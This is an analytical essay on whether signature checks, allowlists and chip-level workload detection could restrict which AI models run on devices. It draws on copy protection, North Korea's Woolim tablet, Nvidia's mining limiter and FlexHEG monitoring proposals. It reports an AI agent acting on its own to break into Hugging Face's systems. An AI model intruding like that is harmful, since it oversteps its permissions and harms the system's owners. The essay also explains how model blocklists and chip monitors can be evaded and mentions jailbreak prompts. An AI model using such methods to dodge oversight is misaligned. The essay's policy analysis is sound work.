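Doctorow's evidence that bans fail and grow stricter comes from the history of copy protection. When software came on floppy disks, publishers put deliberate defects on the disks or made users enter something from the printed manual. Experts removed these checks and shared the altered programs, so only paying customers were inconvenienced. Publishers then turned to encryption, which meant they had to stop people from saving the decrypted file, finding the key or telling anyone else how to find it. A 1996 treaty led to laws against all of this, but copying kept getting easier. When Doctorow spoke, the US Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which would have interfered with how the internet looks up addresses.

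He compared lawmakers to the woman in the nursery rhyme who swallows a spider to catch a fly, then a bird to catch the spider. He used the rhyme again in May 2026, in Pluralistic's *There's no such thing as "age verification"*. Young people get around websites' age checks with virtual private networks, which can make them appear to be in another country. He says politicians from Utah to the UK who were warned of this are now proposing to ban the networks.

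The pattern is real but not inevitable. In 2009, Apple stopped putting copy protection on the songs it sold. In January 2012, a few weeks after the talk, Congress shelved SOPA when Wikipedia and other sites blacked out their pages in protest.

It's also unclear how far the failure of copy protection carries over to locks on devices. Once one person has decrypted a film, everyone else can copy the result. A method for unlocking a phone may spread just as fast, but each owner still has to apply it, often at some risk to the phone. Most people won't bother, so a ban can change what they do even if it fails to stop experts. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, observed something similar about censorship in China, where users generally go to another site when a page fails to load.

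### Heavier grievances than copyright

Doctorow expected the next demands to come from people worried about self-driving cars, 3D-printed gun parts and machines that assemble organisms. He didn't dismiss these worries, and said some future programs would frighten him too. He thought they would all lead to the same request, for a computer that runs every program except the one that scares people. AI models have since prompted this request, so his forecast has been fairly accurate so far. But correctly predicting what people will ask for doesn't show whether they are wrong to ask for it.

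In 2012 he could see the appeal of a lock that let cars run only government-certified software, but he had two objections. Dedicated attackers would get past the lock, so cars would still have to be built to cope with other cars that behaved badly. The lock would also encourage the idea that authorities should control the software in other devices. He was less sure about objecting to locks on airliners and nuclear power stations, because inspectors already visit them without notice and one more layer of control there might not spread into ordinary life.

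This matters for AI because the hardware varies so much. Data centres with thousands of AI chips are a bit like power stations, in that there are few of them and an inspector could find them. Laptops that can run DeepSeek V4 Flash are too numerous and too hard to find for that kind of inspection.

### Zittrain's different worry

Zittrain also feared locked-down computers, but he thought the locks might work too well, whereas Doctorow thought they would fail and do damage along the way.

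His argument starts with what he called generativity, the openness of PCs and the internet to contributions from anyone. This openness produced most of what people value in them, but it also let in viruses and spam, which became more profitable as more people with little technical skill went online. Frustrated users would voluntarily turn to devices that only the vendor could change. Each choice would be reasonable by itself, but together they would leave most people with devices that a vendor could alter at any time. A court or government could therefore order the vendor to alter them.

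Zittrain's main example is a patent case. TiVo, which made video recorders, sued the satellite company EchoStar for building similar recorders into its receivers, and a Texas jury found for TiVo. In August 2006 the judge gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the infringing machines that customers already had. Courts have long ordered the seizure of illegal goods, but in practice officers raided warehouses and didn't go house to house for items such as fake watches. EchoStar's boxes checked regularly for updates, so a single update could have disabled recording in millions of homes. An appeal held up the order, and the companies settled in 2011. In a 2001 case, a court ordered AOL to use its online updates to remove a disputed music player from its customers' software.

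Zittrain used the term "perfect enforcement" for enforcing rules through the device itself. A maker can build a limit into a device from the start, as Microsoft did with its Zune music player, which played a song received from a friend only three times or for three days. The maker can also change the device later under a court order, or use it to watch the owner. A device applies its rule every time, while the police can't be everywhere and may choose to overlook some violations.

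Zittrain also mentioned North Korea, where the law requires radios that receive only official stations. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, objected in a review of the book that the problem was more political than technical. It argued that only a dictatorship that controlled broadcasting and manufacturing could impose such radios, and that better-designed radios wouldn't free anyone. That seems right about North Korea, but it doesn't fully answer Zittrain's argument. The EchoStar order came from an ordinary court in a democracy, and the judge could issue it only because the boxes were tethered.

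### Open and closed devices side by side

Adam Thierer, a free-market critic of this school of thought, argued in *Cato Unbound Debate* (2009) that digital markets change too fast for anyone to gain the control it feared. In his 2008 reviews of Zittrain's book, he had accused Zittrain of offering a false choice, since millions of people loved their iPhones and also used open PCs. Thierer's own phone would run almost anything but got slower the more he tinkered with it, while his wife wanted a phone that made calls, and he saw no reason why they couldn't both have what they wanted. He also quoted the economist Bruce Owen, who argued that suppliers will offer flexibility as long as customers value it. In Technology Liberation Front's *Virginia Postrel Takes on the Zittrain Thesis* (2011), Thierer still maintained that things had never been more open.

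Zittrain changed his position, though not in the direction Thierer wanted. He had finished the book in October 2007, when the iPhone ran only Apple's own programs. Apple let in outside developers in March 2008, and by late that year it was hard to imagine the phone without their apps. Zittrain (2009), in *The End of the Generative Internet*, called this a partial vindication of open systems but thought it might turn out to be the worst of both worlds. Apple could now benefit from outside developers' ideas and still reject any of them. It had rejected some mail and podcast programs for duplicating what the iPhone already did. Zittrain asked readers to imagine Windows run on the same terms, with Microsoft taking 30 per cent of every sale of WordPerfect, or banning it for being too much like Word.

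Zittrain later called such systems "contingently generative" in a 2011 interview, reproduced in Memex's *Zittrain and contingent generativity*. They run outside code only if the maker has approved it, and the maker can later withdraw that approval. He didn't expect competition to solve the problem, because people had good reasons to like these devices and rivals were adopting similar rules. His article *The personal computer is dead*, from the same year, added that governments had noticed the makers' control. Suppressing a book or a website used to take endless work, but now a few notices to a handful of companies might be enough. Apple had already rejected an app by Mark Fiore, a Pulitzer Prize-winning cartoonist, for ridiculing public figures, although it later reversed the decision.

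Later events support each side in part. Berkman Center's *The Future of the Internet* (2013), which Zittrain co-wrote, praised the Mac's Gatekeeper as a possible middle way but warned that the Mac could become as closed as the iPhone if Apple removed the Control-click shortcut. Apple has since removed it without closing the Mac, which favours Thierer. Android's history favours Zittrain, who had wondered in *A fight over freedom at Apple's core* whether its more open model would survive once people loaded apps that broke their phones. Google's new registration rules suggest that it won't survive unchanged. The iPhone opened up mainly because regulators and courts insisted, not because customers went elsewhere.

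Open and closed computers still coexist, as Thierer predicted, which is reassuring for people who just want a choice of devices. But it is the main difficulty for a government trying to keep a particular AI model out of use, because someone whose phone blocks the model can buy a laptop that will run it.

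## Applying signature checks to AI models

A locked iPhone will already run AI models that Apple has never examined. PocketPal AI is a free chat app that Apple reviewed and put in its store. According to the App Store's *PocketPal AI* page, the phone's owner can use the app to search Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, and download a model's weights. The model then answers questions on the phone without an internet connection.

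The app comes without a model, so a new user has to add one from Hugging Face or a local file, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. Another approved app, EdgeLLM, loads any model in GGUF, a common file format for weights, from Hugging Face or Amazon's storage service S3, according to the App Store's *EdgeLLM* page. Any Amazon customer can put a file on S3, so users can load models that no public model library lists.

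The PocketPal app takes up 46 megabytes. Engadget's *How to run a local AI chatbot on your iPhone* reports that a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights takes up 1.81 gigabytes in a similar app. The model file, which Apple doesn't review, can therefore be about 40 times as large as the app Apple reviews.

For now, the models that phone apps offer are small. According to the App Store's *Local LLM* page, the app MITHRIL offers models of up to 9 billion weights. The DeepSeek model that antirez ran on a laptop has 284 billion. The phone's memory limits which models people can run on it, and Apple's lock adds no further limit.

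### Why the lock lets weights through

PocketPal runs AI models on an iPhone without breaking Apple's ban on writing new instructions into memory and executing them. The app copies a model's weights into ordinary memory, and its approved instructions multiply and add them. The phone doesn't check the weights because the processor doesn't execute them.

App signatures routinely cover data as well as code. If a developer puts a model inside an app before submitting it, the app's signature covers the model's weights along with the pictures and sounds. The signature doesn't cover a model file that the computer's owner adds later, because the app has already been signed.

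Apple's written rules don't stop apps from downloading new models either. The *App Review Guidelines* forbid an app to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". A new model changes what PocketPal can do, but the rule covers only code. Another rule lets an app download "additional resources" when it first starts, as long as it tells the user how big they are. A third allows chatbots and plug-ins that aren't part of the reviewed program, but makes the developer responsible for all of them and requires an index of them. Under a strict reading, PocketPal's developer might be responsible for everything on Hugging Face, though Apple has left the app in its store.

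The closest thing to a ban is the Mac App Store's rule that apps may not download code "or resources to add functionality", a description that fits model weights quite well. However, a Mac's owner can install programs from elsewhere, so the stricter wording applies to the less restricted device. These were the rules in April 2026. Apple revised them on 16 October, but ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* doesn't list the rule on downloaded code among the changes.

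Apple does enforce that rule against other AI apps. In March 2026 it blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, which let people describe a program, have an AI model write it and run it inside the app. Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Takedown Lawsuit Explained* reports that Apple objects only to apps that build and run other apps on the phone, not to apps written by AI. So an approved app may not run a small game that its model has written, even though the owner may replace the whole model.

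App reviewers sometimes distinguish programs from data in odd ways. In *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer described an app that let people share prompt templates, which were forms with text boxes and sliders. The app sent the completed prompt to a server. Apple rejected the app on the grounds that it let people "install apps created by other users". This is one developer's account of a dispute, but if it is accurate, Apple treated a few lines of text as a program while letting other apps download gigabytes of model weights as data.

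Apple would not need new hardware to control which AI models run on its devices. It can refuse any app, so it could require every app that runs models to load only those on an approved list. North Korea has already built a very similar system for other kinds of files.

### A tablet that checks data

The Woolim, also spelled Ullim, is an Android tablet that the Pyongyang Informatics Company has sold since at least 2014. Researchers at the German security firm ERNW obtained one smuggled out of North Korea and found that it was an ordinary Chinese tablet with its wireless hardware removed and its software altered. *Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* (Grunow and Schiess, 2017) gives the price of similar tablets as about 180 to 260 euros, so signature checks don't require special equipment.

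The tablet applies code signing to films, songs and documents, opening a file only if it carries one of two signatures. One of these, NATISIGN, is for files the government has approved. The government signs each one with a private 2,048-bit RSA key, and every tablet holds the matching public key. When someone tries to open a film, the player checks the signature against the film and won't play it if the signature is missing or wrong.

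SELFSIGN is for files made on the tablet itself, such as photographs and letters. No official sees these files, so the tablet signs each one when saving it by adding 792 bytes to the end. *Woolim*, a post on ERNW's Insinuator blog, describes the layout. The first 256 bytes are an RSA signature on the file's digest. The next 520 are encrypted and include numbers that identify the tablet. The last 16 hold a length and the word "SELFSIGN". When the owner reopens a photograph, the tablet can confirm that it made the file and that nobody has changed it.

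The apps that open files check the signatures, and the operating system doesn't force them to. The photo gallery, music player, PDF viewer and text editor each call a shared piece of software that examines the signature. Grunow and Schiess noted that only apps that make this call refuse to open unsigned files.

Woolim therefore has to restrict programs as well. It installs only apps on an allowlist, and the installer also checks each app's signature, so an owner can't add a film player that doesn't check films' signatures. Without that restriction, the signatures on films would achieve very little, and the same would be true of signatures on AI models.

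North Korea later moved the signature check into the phone's operating system. *Project Reveal*, a 2022 study of newer devices by Williams and Schiess, found that people had previously opened some unsigned files in the web browser, which didn't check them. When a file arrives on a newer phone, the operating system checks its type, then its signature, and deletes the file if either is unacceptable. The accepted types include dozens of formats for sound, video, pictures and text, but not GGUF, a format for model weights, so such a phone would presumably delete a GGUF file on arrival.

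### What the tablet's owner gives up

A Woolim tablet can't open a photograph taken on another Woolim tablet, because the picture carries the other tablet's identity. 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* describes other restrictions. The tablet takes a screenshot whenever the owner opens an app and records the web pages they visit. The owner can view this record but can't delete it. If someone replaces a core system file, the tablet restarts.

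Rules from late 2020 add legal penalties to the software controls. Installing a "phone manipulation program" can bring three months of forced labour, and owning a phone without the state's blocking software brings a fine. Two escapees told Williams and Schiess that students and programmers had used Chinese software to take control of their phones through the USB port. Later phones blocked this method, which also prevented ordinary file copying over USB.

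SELFSIGN has a weakness that matters for AI models. North Korea produces Windows programs that add a SELFSIGN signature to outside files so that people with permission can load them. The user types in a phone's identity number, and the program signs the files as if that phone had made them, so anyone with a copy of the program can pass off a foreign film as a home video. Williams and Schiess found the signing keys inside these programs. The keys were the same in every version, and the signatures worked on devices from 2014 to 2019.

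Most of this burden comes from checking nearly every kind of file. A government that wanted to control only AI models could let friends keep exchanging photographs and letters. But the device would then have to distinguish files of weights from everything else, which Woolim doesn't have to do. It would also need a list of either forbidden or permitted models.

### Blocking a model by name

A blocklist looks like the milder choice, since it lets every other model run. The simplest version would work like Apple's revocation tickets and list the digest of each banned file.

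A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 gigabytes. Changing the last bit of one weight alters that weight by less than 1 per cent in the usual format, but it completely changes the file's digest. People using the altered copy would probably not notice the change, because quantization rounds every weight far more roughly and still leaves a useful model.

Changing the last bit of one weight in a model with 8 billion weights gives 8 billion possible copies. A list of their digests, at 32 bytes each, would take up 256 gigabytes, 16 times the size of the model. Changing the last bits of two weights gives about 3.2 × 10^19 copies, and changing any combination of last bits gives 2^8,000,000,000, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A program of a few lines can make a new copy in seconds, and the person running it doesn't need to know anything about AI.

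An exact blocklist would still stop people who download a banned model and don't disguise it, which may be most people at first. But once one person publishes an altered copy, everyone else can use it until the authority finds that copy and adds it to the list.

A better blocklist would look for files that are close to a banned one, just as Apple's broader descriptions of malware match variants of a known virus. The device could compare a sample of weights and refuse any file in which nearly all the sampled weights are almost equal to the original's. This would catch every copy made by altering the last bits of the weights. It could probably catch quantized copies too, since the rounded weights stay close to the original ones.

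It would have more trouble with someone who rearranges the model on purpose. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two units in the middle. The first unit multiplies x by 2 and the second multiplies it by 7. Each applies the same simple function f to its result, and the output is 3 times the first plus 5 times the second:

3f(2x) + 5f(7x)

The file stores the weights as 2, 7 and 3, 5. Swapping the two units gives 7, 2 and 5, 3. The output is the same for every x, because the order of addition doesn't matter, but comparing the files position by position finds no match. A layer of 1,000 such units has 1000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. The device could sort the units into a standard order before comparing them, but the evader could then make another change that preserves the output, such as doubling one number and halving another.

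Recognising a model by its answers or by the chip's activity removes the need to compare files, but the model has to start running first.

Matching by closeness also can't distinguish safe versions of a model from unsafe ones, and better engineering won't change that. A hospital's version, fine-tuned on medical images, and a version whose maker has removed the safeguards may both be very close to the original. Closeness is therefore a reasonable test if a government wants to ban the original and everything derived from it, but not if it wants to permit the original and ban only the unsafe copies.

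### Approving models one at a time

With an allowlist, a device loads a file only if an authority has signed it. The device therefore rejects all 8 billion one-bit variants of a banned model, and every rearranged copy, without having to recognise them. It also rejects a completely new model, which no blocklist could do. The authority's problem is then how many harmless files the device also rejects.

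Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports over 3 million models on the site. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the company's mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million. If the 2.43 million figure is from the start of the year, as seems likely, people were adding about 2,500 a day.

Most of these are variations on other people's models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 151,448 derivatives, and users were adding 180 to 210 more each day, according to a passage of the report that Constellation Research quoted. An authority couldn't just ask the original developers to vouch for these derivatives. The AI Wire reports that the Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the format that phone apps use.

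A large organisation can handle 2,500 models a day as a number of files, since Apple rejected nearly 1.93 million app submissions in 2024, according to Gadget Hacks, or more than 5,000 a day. But a model is harder to review than an app, whose buttons a reviewer can try, because it has no fixed set of features and accepts any text. If testing each new model took one person one day, keeping up would require about 2,500 testers working seven days a week, and a day is not long to look for everything a capable model might do.

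The authority could reduce the work by approving only the most downloaded models. About 44,000 repositories, 1.5 per cent of the total, account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, so most users would keep the models they already have. An authority worried about dangerous capabilities could also set a size limit that exempts most models with fewer than a billion weights, which account for 83 per cent of all downloads. Either rule would mainly burden people who experiment with large models, the kind of outsiders Zittrain wanted to protect.

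Quantized copies of an approved model don't need full testing. If the program that rounds the weights is public and gives the same result every time, the authority can run it on the approved model and sign the output. It might still want to run some tests on the output, because very rough rounding can change how a model behaves. This method doesn't work for fine-tuned models, because their new weights depend on training data that the authority may never have seen.

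Some fine-tuned models never appear on a website. The hospital with its medical images may have good reasons to keep its version private, but a strict allowlist would require it to send the file to the authority before using it. The allowlist could exempt models made on the owner's own machine, as SELFSIGN does for photographs. This exemption would have the same weakness, because someone could download a banned model, train it for a minute on a few sentences and present the result as home-made. To prevent that, the device would have to check which model the owner started from, which would require either a lock on the training program or a reliable way to recognise disguised copies.

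Even a short list needs upkeep. The iPhone app PocketModel offers a selected catalogue of models and stores a checksum, a kind of digest, for each file. One update corrected the checksums for some Gemma, Llama and Qwen entries, according to the App Store's *PocketModel* page. A wrong entry is a nuisance in an app like this, but on a compulsory allowlist it would stop every device from loading a legitimate model until somebody corrected the entry.

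### Model signing as it exists now

People already sign AI models for a different purpose. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing them in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a record of where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

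A model usually comes as a folder of files containing the weights (perhaps in several pieces), the settings, and a table for turning text into tokens. The signing program calculates a digest of each file and signs a list of the digests. It saves the signed list as a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

The user verifies a model by running a short command and stating whose signature to expect. The format accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and plain keys. It also accepts Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an existing online account, so the signer doesn't have to manage a long-term key.

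Signature checks protect against real attacks. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's work on AI, described copies of Meta's Llama models that security researchers had uploaded to Hugging Face to show that a familiar name doesn't make a model genuine. He also mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with saved weights. In both cases, the victim wants the real model and would welcome a warning that a file is wrong.

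Model publishers have been the first to adopt signing. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing data and models, has been working with the group to sign models as people upload them and check the signatures on its own servers. Users can repeat the check or ignore it. Maruseac could imagine that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used toolkits for building and running models, would one day not load a model whose signature fails.

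That refusal would put the check inside the program that opens the file, as on the first Woolim tablets. But PyTorch is open-source software, so a user can delete the check. Turning today's model signing into a lock would take three changes. The device would have to accept only an authority's signature instead of one the user chooses, refuse anything else, and stop the owner from replacing the program that checks. The first two changes take only a few lines of code, but the third requires a locked computer.

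As with apps, a valid signature is not evidence that a model is safe, and someone who removes a model's safeguards can sign the result. Maruseac wants signatures because people can't tell from the weights whether a model is malicious and find out only when they run it. An authority that signed models would therefore have to rely on testing, despite its limits.

Some of the group's plans would make an authority's work easier. The group wants signed statements that one model is a quantized copy of another, or that a developer trained a model on a particular data set. With enough of these statements, someone who discovered a fault in a data set could find every model trained on it, and an authority could find the descendants of a model it had withdrawn. But developers would have to record these links themselves, and someone building on a banned model would have an obvious reason to leave them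 out.

### Can any file be a model?

The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, argued that rules of this kind can't work without controlling personal computing as a whole. All data are ones and zeros, so a computer can read the same file as text or as the weights of a neural network. Future AI systems might also store information in spreadsheets and databases. A rule that restricted models would therefore have to restrict large amounts of data in general, and an agency would have to monitor what people do on their own computers.

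Text can be read as model weights. A computer stores the word "Hi" as the numbers 72 and 105, which together take up 16 bits. Read as a single number in a standard 16-bit format for weights, the same bits mean 8.8203125. An inference program could load a whole novel this way and use the resulting numbers in its multiplications.

Running the text of a novel as if it were model weights would produce nonsense, because training selects one arrangement of billions of numbers from a vast number of useless ones. The difficulty is that someone can disguise a real model as something else. They could store the weights as the colours of a very large picture, or encrypt them so that they look like random noise. A device that searched its disk for weight files would miss both.

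A device could catch weights disguised as a picture without searching the disk. To use the weights, somebody has to turn the picture back into numbers and load them into an inference program, and by then they are clearly weights. On a phone that runs only approved apps, each approved inference program could check the numbers as it loads them, so disguising the file would achieve nothing.

Togelius is right about ordinary PCs, because the owner can write or download an inference program that doesn't check the weights. To enforce a list of models on such a machine, an authority would first have to control which programs run on it, as North Korea does on the Woolim. A check on weights is close to useless without that control, though it does add something on a locked computer.

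Interpreters leave a gap even on locked computers, because they can run an inference program that arrived as data. The most important interpreter is the web browser. A web page can include an inference program written in JavaScript, such as Hugging Face's Transformers.js, which can download a small model and run it on the visitor's device with no app to review. People have even built GPT-2, an early language model, in a spreadsheet. These routes are slower or more limited than a dedicated app, but a strict authority would have to restrict them all, which would take it some way towards the general control of computing that Togelius fears.

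His conclusion is still too broad. He wrote that any effective regulation of AI would have to extend to personal computers, but a government can regulate the few companies that train the largest models, or the services that host them, without restricting personal computers. He also had no reason to look for a less intrusive form of control, since he considers the danger imaginary and wants governments to ban attempts to regulate large models. His argument is strongest against rules on which models people may run at home.

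He also pointed out that researchers have often reached the same ability by different methods, so a rule aimed at one method encourages work on the others. Signatures don't solve this problem, because an allowlist of neural networks would not cover a system that did the same job without anything resembling weights. Such a system would be covered by an allowlist of programs, but only if the reviewers understood what it was for.

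### Which model runs, and what people ask of it

Even if all of this worked and a computer ran only models that a careful authority had signed, the owner could still ask those models for anything, because a signature check only controls which model runs.

A recent attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem. According to The AI Wire's summary of the company's report, an AI agent acting on its own initiative broke into Hugging Face's systems in a sustained attack. The security team captured the attack code and asked leading hosted models to analyse it, but the models' safeguards blocked the request. The team then used a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse the code.

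A model that can explain how an attack works can probably help someone carry one out. If an authority had kept GLM-5.2 off its approved list for that reason, the defenders could not have used it either. If the authority had approved the original but not yet the quantized copy, the defenders would have had to find hardware for the full-size model or wait for a ruling during the intrusion.

Signatures can cover a little more than a model's weights. The OpenSSF format treats a model as a folder of files, and OpenSSF plans to use it for the standing instructions that people give to AI agents. An authority could approve a model only as part of a package that includes fixed instructions, a filter for harmful requests and an app that always applies both. It could also use the phone's sandbox to block the model's access to the network or to other apps' files. These measures would limit what the model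 can act on, and the filter would catch some harmful requests, but they would not stop someone from asking a question that looks acceptable and misusing the answer.

North Korea's engineers ran into the same limit with the Woolim tablet. Its owner can write anything in the text editor, and the tablet signs the document automatically, because no official could approve each letter in advance. Signatures only control what comes into the tablet, so the state needs surveillance, in the form of screenshots and inspections, to control what people do with it. Controlling how people use an AI model at home would likewise mean recording their conversations with it or having another program read them.

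Text can also change what a model will do. People share prompts that get models to ignore their safeguards, and a long enough set of instructions can turn a general chatbot into a specialised tool without changing its weights. The Apple reviewer who rejected the app for sharing prompt templates may have been wrong about what the phone was executing, but had a point, because a prompt directs a model in something like the way a program directs a processor. Apple can keep an app full of prompts out of its store, but anyone who has seen one of the prompts can type it into an approved model.

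## Chips that recognise and restrict a workload

A chip has to do the multiplications to run a model, even if someone has disguised the model's file. A lock in the chip could therefore be based on the workload, which is the computation the chip is carrying out, such as drawing a game, mining a currency or running a model, instead of on files and signatures. In principle this would work even on an ordinary PC whose owner had written the inference program. Nvidia tried this kind of lock on its gaming cards in 2021 to restrict cryptocurrency mining.

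### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because other people wanted them for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners competed to guess a number that a hash function would turn into a low enough output, and a successful guess earned new currency. A good graphics card could make tens of millions of guesses a second.

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that it would deliberately limit cryptocurrency mining on its next gaming card, the RTX 3060. The card's driver software would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about half, according to the company's statement in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Announces GPUs Dedicated to Cryptomining*. Nvidia did not say which attributes. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the aim was to get cards to gamers. He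 acknowledged that Nvidia's chips are programmable and that owners keep finding new uses for them. His examples included deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

Nvidia also had a commercial motive, because it was launching a separate line of cards for miners. The fastest of these would make 86 million guesses a second on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 gaming card made 98 million on 224 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. Unless the mining cards were very cheap, miners had little reason to buy them while gaming cards could mine at full speed.

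Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (software stored on the card itself) would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. The handshake relied on signature checks, so an owner couldn't simply install an altered driver.

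The limiter failed less than three weeks after the card went on sale. In mid-March Nvidia released a test driver for developers that still contained some internal code, which turned the limiter off in some configurations. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported tests by the German site HardwareLuxx, which measured over 41 million guesses a second, compared with the card's previous best of 21.7 million.

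*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) points out that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, not because anyone had broken the cryptography. The driver had no expiry date, so Nvidia could take it off its website but couldn't stop people from sharing copies and using them indefinitely. Apple avoids this problem on the iPhone by approving each installation separately, which lets it stop approving a bad version. The damage from Nvidia's mistake was limited because some of the driver's other checks still worked. In a machine with several cards, only the main one ran at full speed, so hobbyists gained more than large mining operations did.

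Nvidia restored the limiter on the RTX 3060 with a new driver at the end of April, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the company was extending the limiter to newly made cards of three more models and labelling those cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards that people already owned did not change, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

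The LHR version lasted longer. One mining program restored 70 per cent of the speed, and early in 2022 a hacking group threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its demands. A full bypass arrived about a year after the LHR cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. It raised the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti from 85–88 million guesses a second to 117 million. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement, and some earlier downloads advertised as bypasses had contained malware.

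In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. Nvidia's next major driver release apparently removed its mining limiter, though Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature* relied on reports from users. One user measured 112 million guesses a second on an RTX 3080 Ti with ordinary mining software.

Despite all this, the limiter may have served its purpose. It only had to make gaming cards a worse investment for miners, and for most of a year it probably did. Smith estimated the profit from an RTX 3060 without the limiter at around five dollars a day. At half speed, the income halves but most of the electricity bill remains, so the profit falls by more than half.

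Halving the speed of an AI model would deter hardly anyone. The DeepSeek model on antirez's laptop would drop from 27 tokens a second to 13 or 14, which is still faster than most people read. A limiter for AI would have to be much harsher. At 1 per cent of full speed, a 100-word answer (about 130 tokens) would take eight minutes. A limit that severe would also ruin any game or simulation that the chip misidentified as an AI model.

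### Why AI is harder to recognise than mining

Every Ethereum miner had to run the same calculation, because the network rejected answers from any other. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total, scattered across a data set of more than four gigabytes. At 41 million guesses a second, an RTX 3060 had to read about 336 gigabytes a second, close to its memory's maximum of 360. Mining therefore kept the card reading small, scattered pieces of memory at nearly full speed all day, which games rarely do. Nvidia never revealed whether its driver looked for this pattern, but a miner could hardly have hidden it, since fewer reads meant fewer guesses.

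AI workloads are not fixed in this way. No network checks a chatbot's answers against a standard, so an owner can round the weights differently, reorder the units or divide the work in an unusual way and still have a useful model. If a detector recognises one version, the owner can try another.

Neural networks also share their main operation, matrix multiplication, with much of the other work that graphics chips do. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To turn a point in a game by 90 degrees, the chip multiplies the point's position by a matrix with two rows, (0, −1) and (1, 0). For the point (3, 2), the calculation is:

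0 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = −2

1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3

The point moves to (−2, 3). A neural network layer with two inputs and two units starts with the same calculation, with its four weights in place of 0, −1, 1 and 0. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the chip is turning a spaceship or completing a sentence.

Matrix size is a better clue to whether a chip is running a game or a language model. Games mostly draw with matrices of four rows and four columns, while a language model's matrices have thousands of each. But some scientific programs also use very large matrices, and many new games run a neural network to sharpen the picture, so a chip that blocked all neural networks would degrade those games.

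Running a language model leaves a pattern in the memory traffic. A model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits each, takes up four gigabytes, and a simple inference program reads all of it for every token, in the same order each time. A detector could look for that repetition, but it could also flag a weather simulation, which goes through the same large grid at every step. The detector would also need updating whenever AI developers changed their designs. DeepSeek's model already departs from the pattern, because it uses only a few of its experts for each token.

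### Scanning a workload or making the user declare it

The most detailed proposals for recognising AI workloads concern data centres. In *Part II* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) described a separate processor that would monitor each AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They wanted AI developers to be able to prove to a regulator or a rival country that they were keeping to an agreement, without revealing how they build their models.

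The monitor could scan workloads that developers haven't changed, classifying them by signs such as power use, memory traffic and communication between chips. Several of these signs together might reveal, for example, whether a developer was doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). An AI model running on site could examine the logs, so that nothing confidential had to leave the building.

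Petrie and Aarne expected such a scanner to flag some harmless programs and miss some restricted ones. On home computers, even a low rate of false alarms would disrupt many users. If 100 million computers each ran ten demanding programs a day and the scanner wrongly flagged one program in 10,000, it would interrupt 100,000 harmless programs daily. Petrie and Aarne suggested that a developer could contest a false alarm by finding a simpler harmless program that sets off the same alarm, but few gamers could do that.

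Evading the scanner would also be easier at home. A developer in a data centre who needs to avoid being caught has to be careful about experimenting, especially as inspectors could later run old logs through a better scanner. Most people at home wouldn't mind setting off the scanner, so they could keep altering a forbidden workload until it passed, and once one of them succeeded, others could copy the method. The alterations might slow the model down, which Petrie and Aarne thought could make even an imperfect scanner worthwhile in some situations.

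Another option is to make developers declare what their chips are computing. Their software would list every operation, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another, and every transfer of data between chips. The monitor would assemble these into a compute graph, a record of which earlier results each result was calculated from, and check the graph against the rules. To catch false declarations, the monitor could recalculate a random sample of the results.

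Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. Suppose an owner makes false declarations about 10,000 results, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rechecking each one. The chance that it misses them all is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Developers can declare a workload's operations in advance only if their order doesn't depend on the data. Models such as DeepSeek's select their experts while running, so their software would have to declare each operation as it happened. Declaring operations as they happen also avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, because the monitor checks what the chip has done and doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

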